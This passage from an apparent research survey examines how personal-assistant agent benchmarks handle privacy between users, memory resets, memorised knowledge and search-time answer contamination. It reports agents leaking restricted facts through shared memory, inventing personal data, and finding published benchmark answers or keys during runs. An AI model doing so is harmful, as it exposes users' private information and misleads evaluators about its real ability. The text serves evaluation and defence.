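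Every fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task calls for it and another for which users may know it. A visibility violation occurs when a fact reaches a user who shouldn't have it, for instance through a memory store that the user's agent can read. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the system gathered.

In the memory experiment, each user had an agent. The agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly with one another, and the team tried four arrangements:

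- With no memory, an agent worked from the scenario and the messages it had sent or received.
- With private memory, each agent kept notes that only it could read.
- With shared memory, every agent read and wrote the same notes.
- With hybrid memory, each agent had both kinds and decided what to put where.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with strict instructions to protect privacy.

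| Memory | Violations, coordinator | Completeness, coordinator | Violations, direct | Completeness, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 58.9% | 13.4% | 53.9% |
| Private | 10.1% | 54.3% | 13.4% | 47.1% |
| Hybrid | 36.5% | 65.5% | 33.9% | 66.9% |
| Shared | 34.8% | 66.4% | 34.4% | 68.2% |

Moving from private to shared memory raised completeness by 12 points with a coordinator and 21 without one. It also raised violations by more than 20 points in both cases. Agents exchanged far fewer messages because they could look up facts instead of asking for them. Nearly all the violations involved the shared notes, which on their own exposed about 34% of the restricted facts.

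Hybrid memory leaked about as much as fully shared memory. An agent could keep sensitive facts in its private notes, but the model kept writing restricted facts into the shared ones. Private memory did not fully isolate users either, because the agents still talked to one another, and one user's agent could record what it learned from another's in its own notes.

Stricter privacy instructions reduced both violations and completeness. In a smaller test of hybrid memory with a coordinator, violations fell from 54.7% with no privacy instruction to 40.6% with the strictest one, while completeness fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. Gupta and colleagues designed the scenarios so that a system could complete each task without a violation, which means the agents were withholding facts they could properly have shared.

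These percentages are probably more reliable for comparing arrangements than for estimating how often a real system would leak. Gupta and colleagues counted a fact as exposed if it leaked in any of three runs, which gives higher figures than averaging over the runs. Human annotators agreed with the labels for who may know a fact only 80.6% of the time. Both problems affect all the arrangements, so neither seems large enough to explain a gap of more than 20 points between private and shared memory.

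These results contrast with those from CrossLearnBench, although the two benchmarks count leaks differently. One likely reason is the kind of information involved. When Gupta and colleagues gave a single agent all the facts, it included 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts, such as the reason for Avi's absence, and 42.9% of the facts that merely looked relevant. The private files in CrossLearnBench mostly resemble the unrelated personal details.

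Another likely reason is whether software or the model decides what other users can read. MIXUA's software keeps protected entries out of the shared stores, and ShareMem's software limits preference searches to the current user. In Gupta and colleagues' shared and hybrid arrangements, the model had to decide what was safe to write in notes that everyone could read. MIXUA still depends on a model to separate protected material from reusable material, but software controls leave fewer opportunities for a mistake to reach another user.

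### What isolated and multi-user tests are good for

When users share files or memory, the same notes can make an assistant more useful and expose information users would rather keep private. An isolated test leaves out both effects, which is a strength or a weakness depending on what the evaluator wants to know.

Isolation has clear advantages for measuring how well a system handles one person's files. When a system gets a question about Bei wrong, the evaluator can look for the cause in Bei's files and the system's handling of them, without having to check whether Victoria's calendar interfered. The score also doesn't depend on who else is in the benchmark. Adding a fourth user to HippoCamp would leave the isolated scores for the first three unchanged, but could change every pooled score.

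Isolation also stops information from other users from raising an agent's score, as long as the evaluator clears the agent's memory as well as restricting its files. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, shared memory raised scores by up to 16 points. A gain that large could easily rank a system that reads files badly above one that reads them well.

Profile-isolated evaluation can't test whether a system would disclose one user's information to another. An assistant that would show Adam's contracts to anyone who asked gets the same score as one that would refuse. A company that wants one assistant for all its staff needs to know which kind it is buying, and would also want to know how much its employees' agents could learn from one another.

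Pooling HippoCamp's files would only partly answer this. Running the same questions with and without the other users' files would show how much accuracy a system loses when those files are added. A third run, with the owner's name on every file, would help explain the loss. If the labels restored the score, the system had been confusing the users. Otherwise, it was probably struggling with the larger collection.

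None of these runs would measure privacy, because HippoCamp's question records don't list which facts each user may know. An answer could be correct for Bei and still mention Adam's court date, and the accuracy judge might well accept it. To catch such leaks, the team would have to add something like CrossLearnBench's planted facts or PiSAs' labels, and report them separately from accuracy.

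## Clearing state between questions

A reset returns the environment and the agent's memory to a fixed starting state. This erases the agent's notes from earlier questions and undoes its changes to the files, which profile isolation doesn't do. The evaluator has to decide what to reset and how often.

### What an agent can leave behind

Several kinds of state can survive from one question to the next:

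- Agent memory: notes, stored preferences and saved procedures.
- Edited files: anything the agent changed, moved or deleted, and any new files it saved.
- Caches: the stored results of slow steps, such as the text of a scanned page.
- Search indexes: an index of the user's files may come to include the agent's own drafts, and some agents also index their past sessions.
- Chat history and product memory: in a hosted agent, an open conversation contains the earlier questions and answers, and the product may store facts about the account holder for later conversations.

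An agent's state is often stored in several places, so clearing one can leave the others intact. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that learn from a long series of tasks, separates an agent's context (its interaction history and written experience) from external state such as its workspace. Rebuilding a container resets the workspace but does not delete notes the agent has stored on another server. Some evaluators want agents to keep such notes. According to Chen and colleagues, the earlier LifelongAgentBench resets the task environment between tasks but lets agents keep records of past attempts.

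### Three reset rules for the same questions

Suppose an evaluator isolates the files correctly and asks a note-taking agent HippoCamp's 581 questions. The published accuracy figures imply that 235 of the questions are about Bei, 123 about Adam and 223 about Victoria. The evaluator could reset everything after each question, only when the profile changes, or never.

| Rule | What the score measures | Does question order matter? | Transfer that remains |
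|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every question | How well a system answers from the files of a user it has no experience of | No | None from earlier questions |
| Reset when the profile changes | Average performance while a system gets to know one user | Yes, within each profile | Between questions about the same user |
| Never reset | Average performance of one system working for all three users in turn | Yes, including the order of the users | Between all questions and all users |

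If the agent were reset only between users, it would have worked on 234 other questions about Bei before reaching the last one. After searching 111 files to find out how long Bei's last stay in Japan was, it might answer another question about that trip from its notes. It could also confuse the pet's health routine with the user's once, then repeat the error in every later question about health.

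Memory also makes the file scores harder to interpret. An agent that answers from notes may open and cite no files, so its file recall is 0% even if it read all the evidence earlier. The evaluator can't distinguish this from an answer that came from the model's weights.

If the evaluator never resets the agent's state, the agent can also carry notes from one user to the next, and it will have the most experience when it reaches the last user. A difference between two users' scores may then partly reflect their order.

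### What HippoCamp specifies

Yang and colleagues explain in detail which files a system can reach, but neither their evaluation protocol nor their project page includes a rule for clearing memory or rebuilding containers between two questions about the same user.

Clearing state makes little difference for Standard RAG and Self-RAG, since neither has a lasting memory. The terminal agents' containers are "profile-specific", which suggests that one container served many questions. But the protocol specifies that a system receives only the question as input, which would rule out chat history from earlier questions. The team most likely started a new conversation for each question, but it is unclear whether they also rebuilt the container. If the agents had only the five file commands, they could have left little behind except perhaps the page images that `return_img` creates. With an ordinary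 terminal, they could have saved notes or edited files.

The isolation rule is unclear about whether systems must clear their state between questions. It requires them to use information that would "plausibly be available within a single user's device environment". An assistant's notes on Bei's earlier questions could well be on Bei's device, so a leaderboard entrant could argue that the rule allows them.

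Yang and colleagues are more explicit about retries. They repeat a run if:

- the software can't extract a final answer from the output;
- the answer is empty;
- a tool failure keeps the system from a file or other resource it should be able to reach;
- the run exceeds a hard time limit.

They sensibly don't repeat a run that produces a wrong answer, because repeating only the wrong ones would raise every score. A repeated run starts "from the same query under the same environment". That could mean a fresh copy of the container or the container the failed run left behind, possibly with half-finished work in it. In EvoLink-Bench, repeated attempts at a task share state by design, and Chen and colleagues count any improvement between attempts as recovery within the task, separately from learning across tasks.

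The team also reports rerunning ChatGPT Agent Mode when file references were missing, which isn't one of the four reasons the retry rule allows. If one of those runs contained a wrong answer, the rerun gave the product a second chance. The evaluation software can record the number of retries, but the published results don't include it, so readers can't tell how much this helped the top-scoring system.

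### MyPCBench restores the whole machine

The clearest example of a full reset is *MyPCBench*, where the agent operates Michael Scott's computer, a Linux desktop with 17 working imitations of web applications such as Gmail, Chase and DoorDash. The applications contain about 42,000 rows of data, including 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders.

The desktop runs as a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. After the first boot, the evaluators save a snapshot, a copy of the machine's state. They restore it before each of the 184 tasks, so every order, message and file from the previous task disappears.

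Clearing state matters because most of the tasks require actions on the computer. Sixty-four are short actions, such as sending Michael's colleague Pam $100, and only 13 are simple lookups. The applications are also linked, so a food order adds a charge to the bank account and a confirmation to the inbox. Another task is to determine whether Michael can afford trips to both Jamaica and Barbados, given his credit-card balance. If earlier tasks had left several orders on the card, the correct answer might change, and the evaluators' scoring criteria would no longer fit the data.

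Retries are also riskier. If an agent sends Pam the money and then crashes, a second run on the same machine could pay her twice.

HippoCamp's questions can be answered without changing the files, so restoring the files is less urgent. It can still matter if an agent can write to them. For one of Adam's questions, the agent has to check his information on manufacturing companies for missing or incorrect parts. An agent might correct the file while checking it, and an agent in a later run would then find nothing wrong.

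A snapshot is also limited because it covers only the virtual machine. The model runs outside it, receiving screenshots and sending back clicks, typing and commands. If the model's software saved notes elsewhere, restoring the desktop would not remove them. This is probably not a problem in *MyPCBench*, since its agents work from a history of their actions and up to 20 recent screenshots, and the paper mentions no long-term memory.

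### How much memory changes scores

Keeping notes between questions can raise a model's score a lot or not at all. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), language models kept a page of notes while working through a test. After each question, the model judged its own answer without seeing the correct one and updated the notes with methods that seemed useful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Detailed prompt" means fuller instructions and an empty page of notes, so comparing the last two columns gives the better estimate of what the notes added.

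| Model and test | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt, no notes | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro Engineering | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 |

The task in Game of 24 is to make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, saved it and reused it on later puzzles. A version of the system that also looked up similar earlier questions reached 99%. Claude kept doing the arithmetic without a program and hardly improved.

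On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Claude's score more than doubled between the first column and the last. But half of that gain came from the better prompt, and the other half was four problems. When Suzgun and colleagues gave Claude its full history of questions and answers instead of selected notes, it scored 26.7%. So leaving one long chat open in a hosted agent could lower the agent's score.

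These models are old, and a current one might write the Python program for every puzzle without needing notes. Game of 24 is also unusually repetitive. HippoCamp's questions vary much more, though many draw on the same user's folders.

Newer models benefit from memory too. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents on 26 scenarios. Most give the agent a fact, procedure or correction in one session and test it in a later one. The software clears the conversation between sessions, so anything the agent carries over must come from its saved memory, skills or files. *PAST-Bench* ran the later tasks with and without access to that saved state, keeping the prompt, tools and grader the same. With access, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, GLM-5.1's from 0.52 to 0.71 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.49 to 0.67.

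All seven models improved when they used Hermes, an agent framework that supplies a model with memory and tools. One of them, MiniMax-M2.7, gained 0.13 with Hermes but lost 0.08 with another framework, Agent-Zero.

Memory probably improves results more in PAST-Bench than it would in HippoCamp. PAST-Bench's later prompts leave out the deciding fact or rule, so an agent without memory often has to guess. In HippoCamp the evidence is always in the files, and notes would mainly save the agent from searching for it again.

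Chen and colleagues found less consistent benefits in longer series of tasks, some of which depended on the results of earlier ones. They tested five agent frameworks under three conditions, which differed in whether an agent kept its earlier state and whether it could update that state after a task. Across 19,635 scored task slots, updating the state did not reliably improve later work, and gains on some tasks often didn't carry over to others. *EvoMemBench*, another 2026 benchmark of agent memory, also covers cases where memory helps and cases where it hurts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that leftover memory always inflates a score, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

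### Should an assistant start afresh every time?

A personal assistant is supposed to learn about its user. A user who has explained that the running log is hers and the vet's letters are about her dog won't want to explain it again next week. Xue and colleagues argue that the relevant question is whether an agent becomes better at serving the same user over time. A benchmark that resets the agent after every question can't measure that improvement.

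This is a good reason to measure learning, but HippoCamp's questions would be a poor way to do it. Nobody corrects the agent between questions, so it can't learn from a user's feedback. The team also merged near-duplicate questions, which removed much of the repetition an assistant could learn from. A single score with memory switched on would combine skill at reading files with skill at taking notes, so a system that reads badly but takes good notes could tie with one that reads well and remembers nothing.

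Evaluators could instead report two results, following the method of Xue and colleagues. They would ask each question once from a clean start and once with the memory built up from earlier questions about the same user:

gain from memory = score with memory − score without memory

The clean score would measure how well the system reads files, and the gain would measure how much its experience with the user helps. Since the gain could depend on question order, evaluators should repeat the test in several orders. Chen and colleagues note that StreamBench, an earlier benchmark of learning from feedback, used five shuffled orders.

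The main obstacle to keeping state between questions is time. ChatGPT Agent Mode took about 13 minutes per HippoCamp question on average, so asking all 581 in sequence would take more than five days, and repeating this in five different orders would take nearly four weeks. Evaluators who reset the agent after every question can run as many questions at once as they have machines or accounts for, but if the agent keeps what it learns about Bei, each question on her profile has to wait for the previous one to finish.

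## What the model already knows

Neither isolating files nor resetting an agent changes what a model learned in training, although Yang and colleagues present isolation as a guard against memorisation. That knowledge could help a model if a user's folders contain public documents or the user is a character the model has read about. A model may also have seen the benchmark's questions and answers in training, or may find them on the web during a run.

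### Public documents in a user's folders

The HippoCamp team changed Adam's imported legal documents more heavily than Victoria's imported financial ones. It removed real names and case identifiers from the legal documents and used the dataset's questions only as a starting point for new ones. A model that had memorised an original contract might still recognise its clauses, but it couldn't supply the new names.

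The financial material keeps at least some real companies, such as Walmart. Victoria's question about Walmart's revenue growth covers the third quarter of fiscal 2025 through the second quarter of fiscal 2026. According to the reference answer, growth in the first three quarters came mainly from more transactions and more items sold, and a higher average bill also contributed in the last quarter.

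Walmart published the last of these results in August 2025. A model whose training data ended in June 2025 could have learned about the first three quarters but not the change in the fourth. A model trained in 2026 could know the whole answer, so the question will be easier for newer models to answer without the files. The results are too recent to have come from FinanceBench, which dates from 2023, so cleaning up the two imported datasets would not remove every public document.

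Another of Victoria's questions is "How might Apple's buyback cadence evolve if cash balances trend lower or rates shift?" A model doesn't need to remember any particular filing to answer this, because general knowledge of Apple and corporate finance suggests that the company would probably slow its buybacks if it had less cash and borrowing cost more. The annotators recorded 17 reasoning steps for the question, one of the longest chains in the benchmark, yet a model might produce an acceptable answer without opening a file.

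Other questions combine a public rule with a private file. For the visa question, a model may have learned the photograph rules in training, but it still has to look at Bei's photographs. Another question is whether the logo in a user's McDonald's video advertisement has enough space around it. The company's logo manual requires a gap as wide as one leg of the Golden Arches, and the agent has to check the gap in the video. An agent that has already learned the rule can skip one search. It could also guess, since the answer is yes or no.

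Stored knowledge could help more with one of Adam's questions, in which the agent drafts a reply to an email about an appeal. The reply relies on a public 2022 judgment from a Singapore family court. A model that had learned the judgment would need to read only the email.

The team's screening would not have caught such questions because it tested whether the files supported each answer, not whether a model could answer without them.

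### Does stored knowledge explain the GPT-5.2 agent's score?

Yang and colleagues suspect that what the model already knows explains part of the score, because the agent's accuracy on factual questions was about twice its file F1. Its accuracy was 48.2% with equal weight for each of the three users and 45.7% with equal weight for each question. The second figure is close to the share of the evidence that the agent found (47.6%).

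Low precision can produce a large gap by itself. If a question has one evidence file, as most do, and the agent cites that file along with four irrelevant ones, recall is 100%, precision is 20% and F1 is 33%. An agent that did this on every question could answer them all correctly from the right files and still have an F1 of 33%.

Similar averages for recall and accuracy don't prove that the agent used the files. It might have found the evidence for half of the questions and correctly answered only the other half.

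If public financial documents were the main cause of the gap, it should be widest for Victoria and narrowest for Bei, whose profile received none of the added documents. The table shows each user's accuracy and file F1 on factual questions, with accuracy divided by F1 in brackets.

| System | Bei | Adam | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal agent, GPT-5.2 | 29.8 / 13.0 (2.3) | 59.2 / 31.6 (1.9) | 55.7 / 29.0 (1.9) |
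| ChatGPT Agent Mode | 31.2 / 20.4 (1.5) | 90.3 / 56.2 (1.6) | 67.0 / 29.3 (2.3) |
| ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.2 / 26.9 (0.9) | 55.3 / 35.7 (1.5) | 36.4 / 17.0 (2.1) |

The ratio is highest for Victoria in two of the three systems, as expected under the explanation, but it is highest for Bei with the GPT-5.2 agent, which counts against it. The Victoria results may also have another cause. Companies repeat the same figures in filings and earnings calls, so a system may have read a correct answer in a Victoria file outside the evidence set. ChatGPT Agent Mode also left out many file references, and it may have had web access.

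Stored knowledge probably isn't the main reason for the GPT-5.2 agent's gap, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that. A closed-book run, in which the model gets the questions but no files, would be much more informative. The agent answered about 238 of roughly 521 factual questions correctly. If GPT-5.2 could answer only ten of them without files, memorisation would explain very little of its score, but if it could answer 100, a large part of the score would not reflect its ability to use files.

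Yang and colleagues don't report a closed-book run, although it would cost far less than the main experiment. Evaluators would have to prompt the model for a best guess, since it might otherwise respond with a request for the files. The run would show only what the model can do without files. A model that can state Walmart's results from memory may still have read the filing in the main experiment, so evaluators would need other tests, such as changing a fact in the files, to find out which source it used.

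### Michael Scott's computer

Most models were probably trained on a lot of text about Michael Scott, the user in *MyPCBench*. The benchmark uses him partly because coding agents could draw on their knowledge of *The Office* to fill his computer with consistent material. His employer, his colleagues Pam and Jim, his girlfriend Holly, his film *Threat Level Midnight* and his Dundies awards all come from the series.

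The prompt already gives every agent Michael's name, his work email address and a list of his applications, so recognising him is no advantage. A model would have an advantage only if it could guess the details that a task depends on.

| Task | What the series could suggest | What only the computer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Send Pam $100 | Pam is a colleague | Whether she is among Michael's contacts |
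| Recruit colleagues for the *Threat Level Midnight* fan club | Who his colleagues are and what the film is | Who is in his professional network, and what the group chat contains |
| Decide whether he can afford trips to Jamaica and Barbados | Nothing useful | The bookings and his credit-card balance |
| Find his usual tip on food deliveries | Nothing useful | His order history |
| Find his airline loyalty tier | Nothing, because the airline is invented | His account |

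Single events also mix predictable and unpredictable details. A model might predict that Michael would take Holly to dinner, but not that he booked Cooper's Seafood House for 7:30 pm on 28 March 2026. The software that builds the computer puts records of that dinner in five applications, including the reservation, a bank charge and a message to Jim asking what to wear.

Knowing the series can also mislead an agent if it trusts the series over the files. Michael eventually leaves Scranton in the series, but in the benchmark he still manages the branch there in 2026. Of the 884 failed scoring criteria that the team classified, 31 involved an agent inventing personal data instead of looking it up. The team doesn't say whether any of the invented details came from the series.

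*MyPCBench* has a further protection that HippoCamp lacks. Its judge sees the agent's actions and screenshots, and 112 of the 184 tasks mainly require an action, such as sending money or booking a table. An agent can't complete a transfer just by knowing about Michael Scott. Guessing is a greater risk in the 13 tasks that look up a single fact and the 11 that ask about a habit. For example, an agent that proposed a 20% tip without checking might be right. Running those 24 tasks without the computer would show how many a model can guess, but *MyPCBench* doesn't report such a test.

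HippoCamp's three invented users are safer in this respect, because no model had been trained on text about Bei Weiwei, for example, before the benchmark came out. That advantage may fade now that the team has published her files and questions and answers about her life.

### Removing questions that models can answer without files

Some benchmarks use closed-book runs as a filter. Arya (2026), in *RECON*, tested memory with 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Software determined the events and the correct answers, and language models then wrote the case files in ordinary prose. Before the main test, Arya filtered the questions as follows:

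1. Take one of the 1,604 questions and remove the case file, leaving the question and any answer choices.
2. Give it separately to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tell each model to rely on what it already knows, and to abstain if it can't answer with confidence.
3. Compare the three responses with the answer key.
4. Remove the question if at least two of the models are right.

This removed 190 questions (11.8%) and left 1,414. The case files were new and fictional, so the models can't have memorised them. They must have guessed, perhaps because one choice looked more plausible than the others or because most cases of that sort end the same way.

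Some of the guesses may have been luck. If three models picked independently and at random from six choices, the chance that at least two would be right is:

3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ = 16/216 ≈ 7.4%

The true share of questions removed because of lucky guesses should be lower, because the models could abstain and not every question is multiple choice. Luck would matter less in HippoCamp, where systems write their own answers. A filter there would mainly remove generic questions and those answerable from public knowledge. For example, Victoria's questions include "I'm thinking about picking up the guitar. How might I get started?" Any model can offer advice on this, although the reference answer considers her circumstances.

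The two-of-three rule also lets some guessable questions through. If only GPT-5.1 can guess an answer, the question stays and GPT-5.1 gains a point for it in the main test. Questions that only models outside the filter can guess also stay. All three filter models were also scored in the main test, alongside systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Since the filter removed questions that suited those three, it may have slightly lowered their scores compared with the rest.

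Telling models to abstain when unsure has a similar effect. A model whose best guess is right half the time might decline to answer in the filter, then give the same guess when it is given a long case file.

A closed-book filter also misses partial knowledge. No model could pick the right photograph without seeing Bei's, so the visa question would stay in the benchmark even if every model already knew the visa rules.

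The filter's most serious gap is that later models may know answers that earlier ones didn't. A filter run in 2025 with models that had not been trained on Walmart's August results would probably have kept the Walmart question, but a model trained a year later might answer it from memory. Arya has also published RECON's questions, so future models may learn the answers to the 1,414 that remain. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the closed-book run for each new model they test.

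A financial analyst would ask her assistant about Walmart, so removing all such questions would also make the benchmark less representative of her work. HippoCamp's evaluators could instead keep the full set and report a second score on the questions that the model being tested gets wrong without the files. The second score would show how much the model gains from reading the files.

Arya also breaks down accuracy by whether the retrieved passages contained all the evidence, which HippoCamp's team could probably do from its saved results. On the questions left after Arya's filter, RAG systems answered 20.6% correctly when they had all the evidence, but only 1.3% when some of it was missing. If HippoCamp's GPT-5.2 agent answered many questions correctly with zero file recall, the case that it used stored knowledge would be much stronger.

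### Training on published answers

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which a benchmark's material can reach the systems it is meant to test. Public tasks and reference answers can enter a model's training data, or developers can tune a system to one benchmark. In company settings, the answers may end up in the index that the system searches, and developers may later train on logs from the evaluation.

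HippoCamp's published records, which contain 46,100 annotations, would be unusually helpful training material. A model trained on them could learn which photograph answers the visa question. It could also learn how Bei arranges her folders, which would help it answer questions that aren't in the benchmark.

HippoCamp's release can't have affected GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about four months earlier, in December 2025. It could affect any model trained on web data collected after April 2026, and outsiders usually can't check whether it did. Two models with the same accuracy, one released before HippoCamp and one after, may therefore differ in how well they read files.

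Benchmark answers could also reach training data by a less obvious route, through evaluation logs. HippoCamp uses GPT-4o as its judge, so every scoring request made through OpenAI's service sends the company a question and its reference answer. Whether such requests can enter later training data depends on the provider's terms and the customer's settings. There is no evidence that this has happened with HippoCamp, but a benchmark with secret answers would have to guard against leaks through the judge as well as through the system being tested.

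The increase in scores from training on published answers is hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues don't measure it, and their data would not be suitable because they examined 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Memorised answers would mostly show up among the successes.

A closed-book run, in which the model answers without the files, can detect the most obvious cases of training on the benchmark. A model should need the files to answer how long Bei's last stay in Japan was, so a correct answer without them would be strong evidence of such training. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence against it, since a model may have learned the answer only well enough to pick it out when given the right folder.

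### Finding the answers during a run

Researchers have better measurements of web lookup. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six sets of medical questions to test agents that search the web repeatedly before answering. They distinguish three levels of contamination. The right-hand column applies these levels to a hypothetical agent with web access working on Bei's visa question.

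| Level | What the agent finds | Example for the visa question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A link that points to the benchmark | A search for "Bei Weiwei" returns HippoCamp's project page |
| Question context | The wording of the question or the source behind it, without the answer | A page quotes the question, or the agent finds the original visa rules |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | The agent opens the published record |

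The middle level is a greater risk in HippoCamp than in a medical exam. An agent that finds the journal article behind an exam question still has some reasoning to do, but a list of the evidence files for the visa question names the correct photograph. Invented names also make the search easier, because few pages other than the benchmark's own are likely to mention Bei Weiwei.

Wang and colleagues detected metadata by matching web addresses against a list of patterns. They detected question context by measuring how much of the question's text appeared on a page. They then used a language model to check whether the page gave the answer. Measured against human labels on one dataset, this check found 83.3% of the explicit answers, with no false positives.

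The table shows results for their main system, Tongyi Deep Research. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of questions for which the agent found an explicit answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Explicit answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
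| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |

MedMCQA consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which many websites reproduce. The agent found the answers to about a quarter of the questions and got roughly 95% of those right. Leaving those questions out would lower its score from 87.3% to about 85%.

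Explicit answers can't account for most of the gain from search on the hardest tests. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, but the agent found explicit answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, though the detector may have missed some. Much of the gain presumably came from ordinary medical sources.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 where its searches returned no sign of a benchmark (20.8%). But the comparison assumes that those 77 questions are as hard as the full set. The agent found explicit answers for only three of the 149, which could have added at most two percentage points. With so few questions, chance could easily explain the rest of the difference.

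Finding a link to the benchmark did not reliably improve accuracy. Questions with such links had higher accuracy in four datasets and lower accuracy in the other two, perhaps because agents search longer on hard questions and so find more pages of every kind. Finding an explicit answer had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 8% of cases just before it found the published answer and in 90% just after. The 8% figure is artificially low because steps with no answer counted as wrong.

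Commercial agents find published answers too. In a test of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Search raised its score only from 97% to 99%, because it could already answer nearly all of them. The amount of leakage is therefore a poor guide to how much a score rises.

These results don't transfer directly to personal files. Exam questions have circulated on revision sites and forums for years, while HippoCamp is a few months old and its answers are probably in only a few places. But an agent can't find facts about Bei anywhere else on the web, so almost any help it got from searching for them would be contamination.

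*MyPCBench* may be more exposed. Its simulated computer can connect to the internet, and the agent has a browser and a command line. The team has published the tasks, the scoring criteria and the file that specifies Michael's finances, contacts and routines. The team recommends running the benchmark offline, but the standard setup doesn't enforce this. An agent that found the file could skip much of the searching, though it would still have to carry out the actions. No agent has been reported to do this.

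### Keeping answers away from models

Each common safeguard works against some of these problems and leaves others alone.

| Safeguard | Public documents learned in training | Benchmark answers learned in training | Answers found during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web access | No effect | No effect | Stops lookup on the web |
| Withheld answers | No effect | Works if the answers have never been public | Works if the answers are also out of the agent's reach |
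| Encrypted answers | No effect | Makes accidental training less likely | Slows a capable agent down |
| New users | No effect if they have the same public documents | Works until the new answers come out | Works until the new answers come out |

Agents in a container are easy to cut off from the web, and Dong and colleagues suggest allowing only approved network addresses when a benchmark runs on the evaluators' own machines. Cutting off the web makes some tasks less realistic. Visa rules change, for example, and a good assistant would check the official website instead of trusting an old PDF in Bei's folders.

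A compromise is to give every agent the same fixed collection of web pages. Wang and colleagues recommend this, but their results show that the evaluator has to choose the pages carefully. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search a restricted set of sources, opened no pages with MedQA answers in their sample of 100 questions. On a test built from articles in the medical database PubMed, its leakage rate was 78%, because PubMed was one of the sources it searched.

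Withholding the answers protects against both training on them and looking them up. Evaluators publish the files and questions, teams submit their systems' answers, and a server returns the scores. But because the files are public, a team could still work out the answers to 581 questions by hand and train on those. If the server returns exact scores, a team could also change one answer at a time and see whether its score rose, so the evaluators would have to limit the number of submissions.

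Secrecy also makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. Dong and colleagues were able to examine failures because the runs were public, and they concluded that 15.3% of those failures came from scoring software errors or broken tasks. HippoCamp's open records let outsiders check the reference answers in the same way. Its team could still write new questions about the same three users and keep those answers private, while leaving the existing records open.

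Encryption is a weaker form of withholding. The publisher encrypts the answers and usually provides the key so that honest researchers can read them. This keeps readable text away from search engines and the programs that collect training data, until someone posts a decrypted copy. An agent that can run code may also be able to decrypt the file if it finds the key, so the key should never be inside the agent's container.

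None of these measures can remove public answers that a model has already learned, so evaluators need new users. *MyPCBench* can build a computer for another person from a single new specification file, although the tasks and scoring criteria would need rewriting to match. Arya's software can generate fresh case files from a new random seed, but models could still learn the style and structure that all its cases share. Creating new users for HippoCamp would take much longer, because the team built the existing ones from interviews and real people's files. If Victoria's replacement also followed Walmart, a model could still have learned the company's results in training.

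## Other ways of dividing private-looking data

HippoCamp draws its boundary around one person's device, which suits an assistant that runs on the device and answers only its owner. Other benchmarks draw the boundary around a job, a project, a set of conversations or the events that one person witnessed. Each boundary blocks different ways of reaching an answer and lets evaluators detect different mistakes.

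### One workspace per job or project

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains five workspaces, one for each of five roles at an internet company: operations manager, logistics manager, researcher, backend developer and product manager. The workspaces average 4,095 files, about six times as many as a HippoCamp user has, and range from 1,379 files for the product manager to 11,020 for the researcher. The 388 tasks require finished work, such as a product strategy that draws on nine files, and the agent usually has to find out which files are relevant.

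For each task, the evaluators' software gives the agent a closed environment containing the right person's workspace. When the agent finishes, the software compares the workspace with a saved original, then deletes new files, restores missing ones and replaces any that the agent changed. Two tasks for the logistics manager therefore start from the same files, whatever the agent did in the first. HippoCamp does not describe such a step between questions.

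Like MyPCBench's snapshot, this reset doesn't clear notes that an agent saves elsewhere, and Hermes, one of the agent frameworks compared, has its own memory.

Tasks can also resemble one another. Tang and colleagues reduced their collected office workflows to 154 scenarios, from which annotators wrote the 388 tasks, about 2.5 per scenario. If versions of one scenario appear in several workspaces, what a system learns in one workspace could help it in another.

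A model may have read many of the workspace files in training, because a crawler filled the folders with public papers, code repositories, reports and presentations. Language models then wrote emails and meeting notes about these documents. The scoring limits how much memorisation helps. Each task has about 19 checks, a fifth of which concern how the agent worked, and the judge sees a record of the agent's actions. Annotators also mapped the files each task depends on, and the evaluators compare this map with the files the agent used. An agent that summarised a paper from memory might pass the checks on content, but the comparison would show that it never opened the paper.

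The best agents passed about 60% of the checks, while people working with AI tools passed 80.7%. Building the benchmark took over 2,500 hours of annotation, including more than three hours of expert time per task.

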